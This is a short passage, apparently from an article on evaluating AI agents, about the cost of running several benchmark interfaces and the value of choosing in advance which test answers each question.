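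Using several tests costs more and makes it easier to publish only the best result. One full run of the comparison by Bechard and colleagues cost about $8,650, including $6,115 for the browser tests. An organisation can save money by leaving out interfaces its agents won't use. It should also decide in advance which test it will use to answer each question, in case one model scores higher in replay and another on the live service.
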